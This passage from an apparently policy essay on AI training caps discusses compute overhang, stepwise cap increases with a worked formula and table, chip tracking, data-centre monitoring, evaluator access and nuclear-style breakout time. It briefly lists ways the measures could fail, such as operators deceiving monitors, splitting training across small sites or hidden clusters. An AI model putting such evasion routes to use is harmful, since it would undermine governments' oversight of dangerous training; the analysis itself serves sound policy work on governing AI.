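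Governments could reduce the overhang considerably without stopping chip research. At Belrose's rate, two years of better chips would let developers do only 1.7 times as much with the same budget. But companies are also buying many more chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* finds that the capacity of the largest site has doubled every seven months, a rate that would increase it about 11-fold in two years. Most of a short pause's overhang would therefore come from purchases and construction, which governments can limit directly.

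Such limits would conflict with Peter Barnett's aim of letting people keep using existing models during a restriction, which would make the restriction cheaper and more acceptable. Companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers, and they could use many of those chips for training as soon as the cap ended. Governments would have to accept some overhang, slow the growth of ordinary AI services, or monitor the chips closely enough to keep the two uses separate.

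### Closing the gap in steps

Raising a cap in steps can spread out the release of an overhang. Suppose the largest training run developers could carry out equals the cap when it takes effect, and the computing power they could use then grows g-fold a year. If the cap stays fixed for T years, developers could then carry out a run g^T times as large as the cap allows.

Now suppose governments start raising the cap by a factor of k every s years, with the first increase s years after the end of the fixed period. After n steps the cap has grown by k^n. Available computing power has also kept growing, and is now g^(T + ns) times the original cap. Setting the two equal gives the number of steps needed to close the gap:

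n = T ln g ÷ (ln k − s ln g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and a fractional answer rounds up to the next whole step. For example, suppose computing power triples every year (g = 3), the cap stays fixed for two years (T = 2), and governments then triple the cap every six months (k = 3, s = 0.5). The gap is ninefold when the fixed period ends and closes after four steps.

| Years since the cap began | Available computing power | Cap | Remaining gap |
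|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 9-fold |
| 2.5 | 15.6 | 3 | 5.2-fold |
| 3 | 27 | 9 | 3-fold |
| 3.5 | 46.8 | 27 | 1.7-fold |
| 4 | 81 | 81 | None |

(Computing power and the cap are multiples of the original cap.)

All four inputs are assumptions. Tripling is close to the growth rate Epoch gives for the largest data centre, about 3.3-fold a year. Closing the gap would take five steps instead of four at 3.3-fold growth, and two steps at twofold growth. Real growth is also uneven, and Epoch expects no site to have meaningfully more capacity than xAI's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027.

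The gap between the cap and developers' computing power never closes if each increase in the cap is no larger than the growth in computing power since the last one. Computing power that triples every year grows by about 73 percent in six months. Raising the cap by only 50 percent every six months would therefore widen the gap, and if the agreement eventually collapsed, the resulting jump in computing power would be larger. Raising the cap by 73 percent each time would keep the gap at ninefold indefinitely.

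The steps in the example limit each increase to threefold, whereas lifting the cap all at once after two years would allow a ninefold jump. But until the gap closes, the steps also let the largest training run grow ninefold a year, compared with the normal threefold. Any schedule that closes the gap has to allow faster growth than usual for a while. Officials who think even normal growth is too fast to be safe would have to limit chip purchases instead, or keep the cap and accept the overhang.

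The ten governments' plan does badly on this test. Suppose they hold their first cap for two years, then double it three times at six-month intervals, keep it at eight times the original for another two years, and then remove it. If computing power triples every year, developers will by then be able to do a run 421 times as large as the original cap, so removing the limit would allow a 53-fold jump in the size of the largest run. If the governments also held growth in computing power to 50 percent a year, the same schedule would end with a jump of only about 16 percent.

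Smaller steps also make a mistake easier to contain, since governments can stop after the first one that produces a dangerous model. But smaller steps help only if officials wait long enough between them to study the new models, as England waited for infection data in 2021.

### What governments would have to keep

Reinstatement also depends on the standby capacity that remains when a restriction ends. The table lists what an AI restriction would need.

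| What to keep | Stage of the lag it shortens | How governments could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Decision | The law expires, or a court rules that it doesn't cover the order |
| Chip tracking | Detection and enforcement | Smuggling, sales to many small buyers, or chip factories that inspectors cannot visit |
| Monitored data centres | Detection and enforcement | Operators learn to deceive the monitors, or train a model across many small sites |
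| Evaluators with access | Detection | Developers withhold evidence |
| Trained staff | All stages | Budget cuts after a quiet period |
| Drills | All stages | Officials stop holding them |

If the law behind a restriction stays in force after the restriction is lifted, officials don't have to find a legal basis for reinstating it in the middle of an emergency. The dispute over the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran showed that the law has to provide for inspectors as well as the restriction.

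Chip tracking is easier to keep than to rebuild. Most of the world's AI computing power is still in relatively few large data centres, but Peter Barnett warns that the number of chips elsewhere is growing quickly, through legal sales as well as smuggling. He wants governments to find existing stockpiles and require new chips to report their location through a mechanism that owners cannot switch off. He would also limit direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from cloud companies instead.

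Peter Barnett plays down some drawbacks of these measures. A university that could no longer buy its own chips would depend on a few large companies, some of which compete with it in AI research. People who worry about a ratchet would also notice that, as Barnett himself says, the equipment for slowing AI is largely the same as the equipment for stopping it. He considers the measures relatively cheap and points out that they do not halt AI development, but they would make it easier for a government to impose a halt. Whether that is a benefit or a danger depends on how far people trust that government.

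Some governments might hoard chips if they expected a global ban, to keep training in secret. A credible threat of reinstatement could therefore make reinstatement harder. Inspections before a crisis would help, but Peter Barnett expects governments to be reluctant to open military data centres. He thinks leaders might agree if they saw no other way to avoid a dangerous race, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they allowed intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites.

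Monitoring equipment in a data centre has to distinguish training from ordinary use without revealing too much about customers' work. Peter Barnett describes the existing tools as early work that cannot yet be relied on against a determined government. If rivals did not trust the tools, the last resort would be to switch the chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm it. This would also stop harmless uses of AI, so reinstating a limit would be much more disruptive and governments would be slower to do it. Better monitors would make violations easier to find and restrictions less disruptive to reinstate.

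Evaluators need access to the evidence and the right to pass it on to officials. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), evaluators with access to internal data estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as in an earlier period. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers speed up, but METR could still publish its main conclusions and say that evidence had been redacted.

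Anthropic's reason makes sense for a public report, since publishing a faster way to build AI could add to the danger. But a regulator deciding whether to reinstate a cap could not check METR's judgement without the missing evidence. The law could require developers to show that evidence to officials in confidence. Peter Barnett goes further, suggesting permanent inspectors inside AI companies, like those the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission places at nuclear plants. These inspectors might notice within weeks a change that occasional assessments would miss for months.

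Staff who never use their skills will probably lose them, as some polio programmes did after the vaccine switch. Regular drills would give them practice and measure how long a response takes. Once a year, the ten governments' inspectorate could ask a developer to run a harmless program that looks like an oversized training run, without telling the monitoring staff. The inspectorate would record how long the staff took to notice, officials to decide, and the data centre to stop. If detection took 80 days instead of 20, the governments would find out before a real emergency.

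Political will to reinstate a restriction may be the hardest thing to preserve. Peter Barnett expects people and businesses to become more dependent on AI, and companies to gain more influence as their products spread. A regulator could still have its inspectors and its law but find nobody willing to use them. Letting existing models keep running would make reinstating a training cap less disruptive, though it would not help if one of those models was the danger.

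### Breakout time

Governments need a way to judge whether their standby capacity is good enough. Nuclear negotiators use breakout time, which is how long a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb if it abandoned its limits. The 2015 deal with Iran aimed to keep breakout time at a year or more, so that other governments would have time to respond.

For AI, breakout time would be how long a developer would need to get from what the rules allow to a dangerous model by the quickest route. Governments can stop the developer only if this is longer than the reinstatement lag. A developer that needs a new data centre might take two years, but one with a suitable data centre already running might need only the 90 days of training.

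Breakout time can fall even if nobody acquires more chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 90 days to train on 100,000 chips. On a hidden cluster of 10,000 chips it would take about 900 days, if the time depends only on the number of chips. If training methods improve threefold a year, the time falls to 300 days after one year and 100 days after two. If they improve 60-fold a year, the highest estimate Peter Barnett cites, it falls to 15 days after one year. An inspectorate with a 60-day lag could then no longer rely on stopping the run, though it would have been fast enough a year earlier.

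AI models that help with research shorten breakout time too. Each increase in a cap may give developers a better model to help build the next one, so the governments could have less time to respond after each increase even if the inspectorate stayed the same. Before approving an increase, they would need to estimate the breakout time that would follow it.

Such estimates will be much less precise than those for uranium, which inspectors can weigh. Peter Barnett warns that governments may recognise a point of no return only after passing it, so he recommends acting early. A less demanding approach is to leave a wide margin. If an estimate of breakout time could be three times too long, governments with a four-month lag should want an estimate of at least a year.

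By that standard, the ten governments are too slow even with a full inspectorate. Their lag is 60 days, so they need an estimated breakout time of 180 days, but a developer with enough chips can finish a run in 90. Half of the lag is the 30-day wait before the snapback takes effect. If the treaty let inspectors suspend a suspicious run during that wait, the lag would fall to 30 days, and a breakout time of 90 days would just meet the standard.
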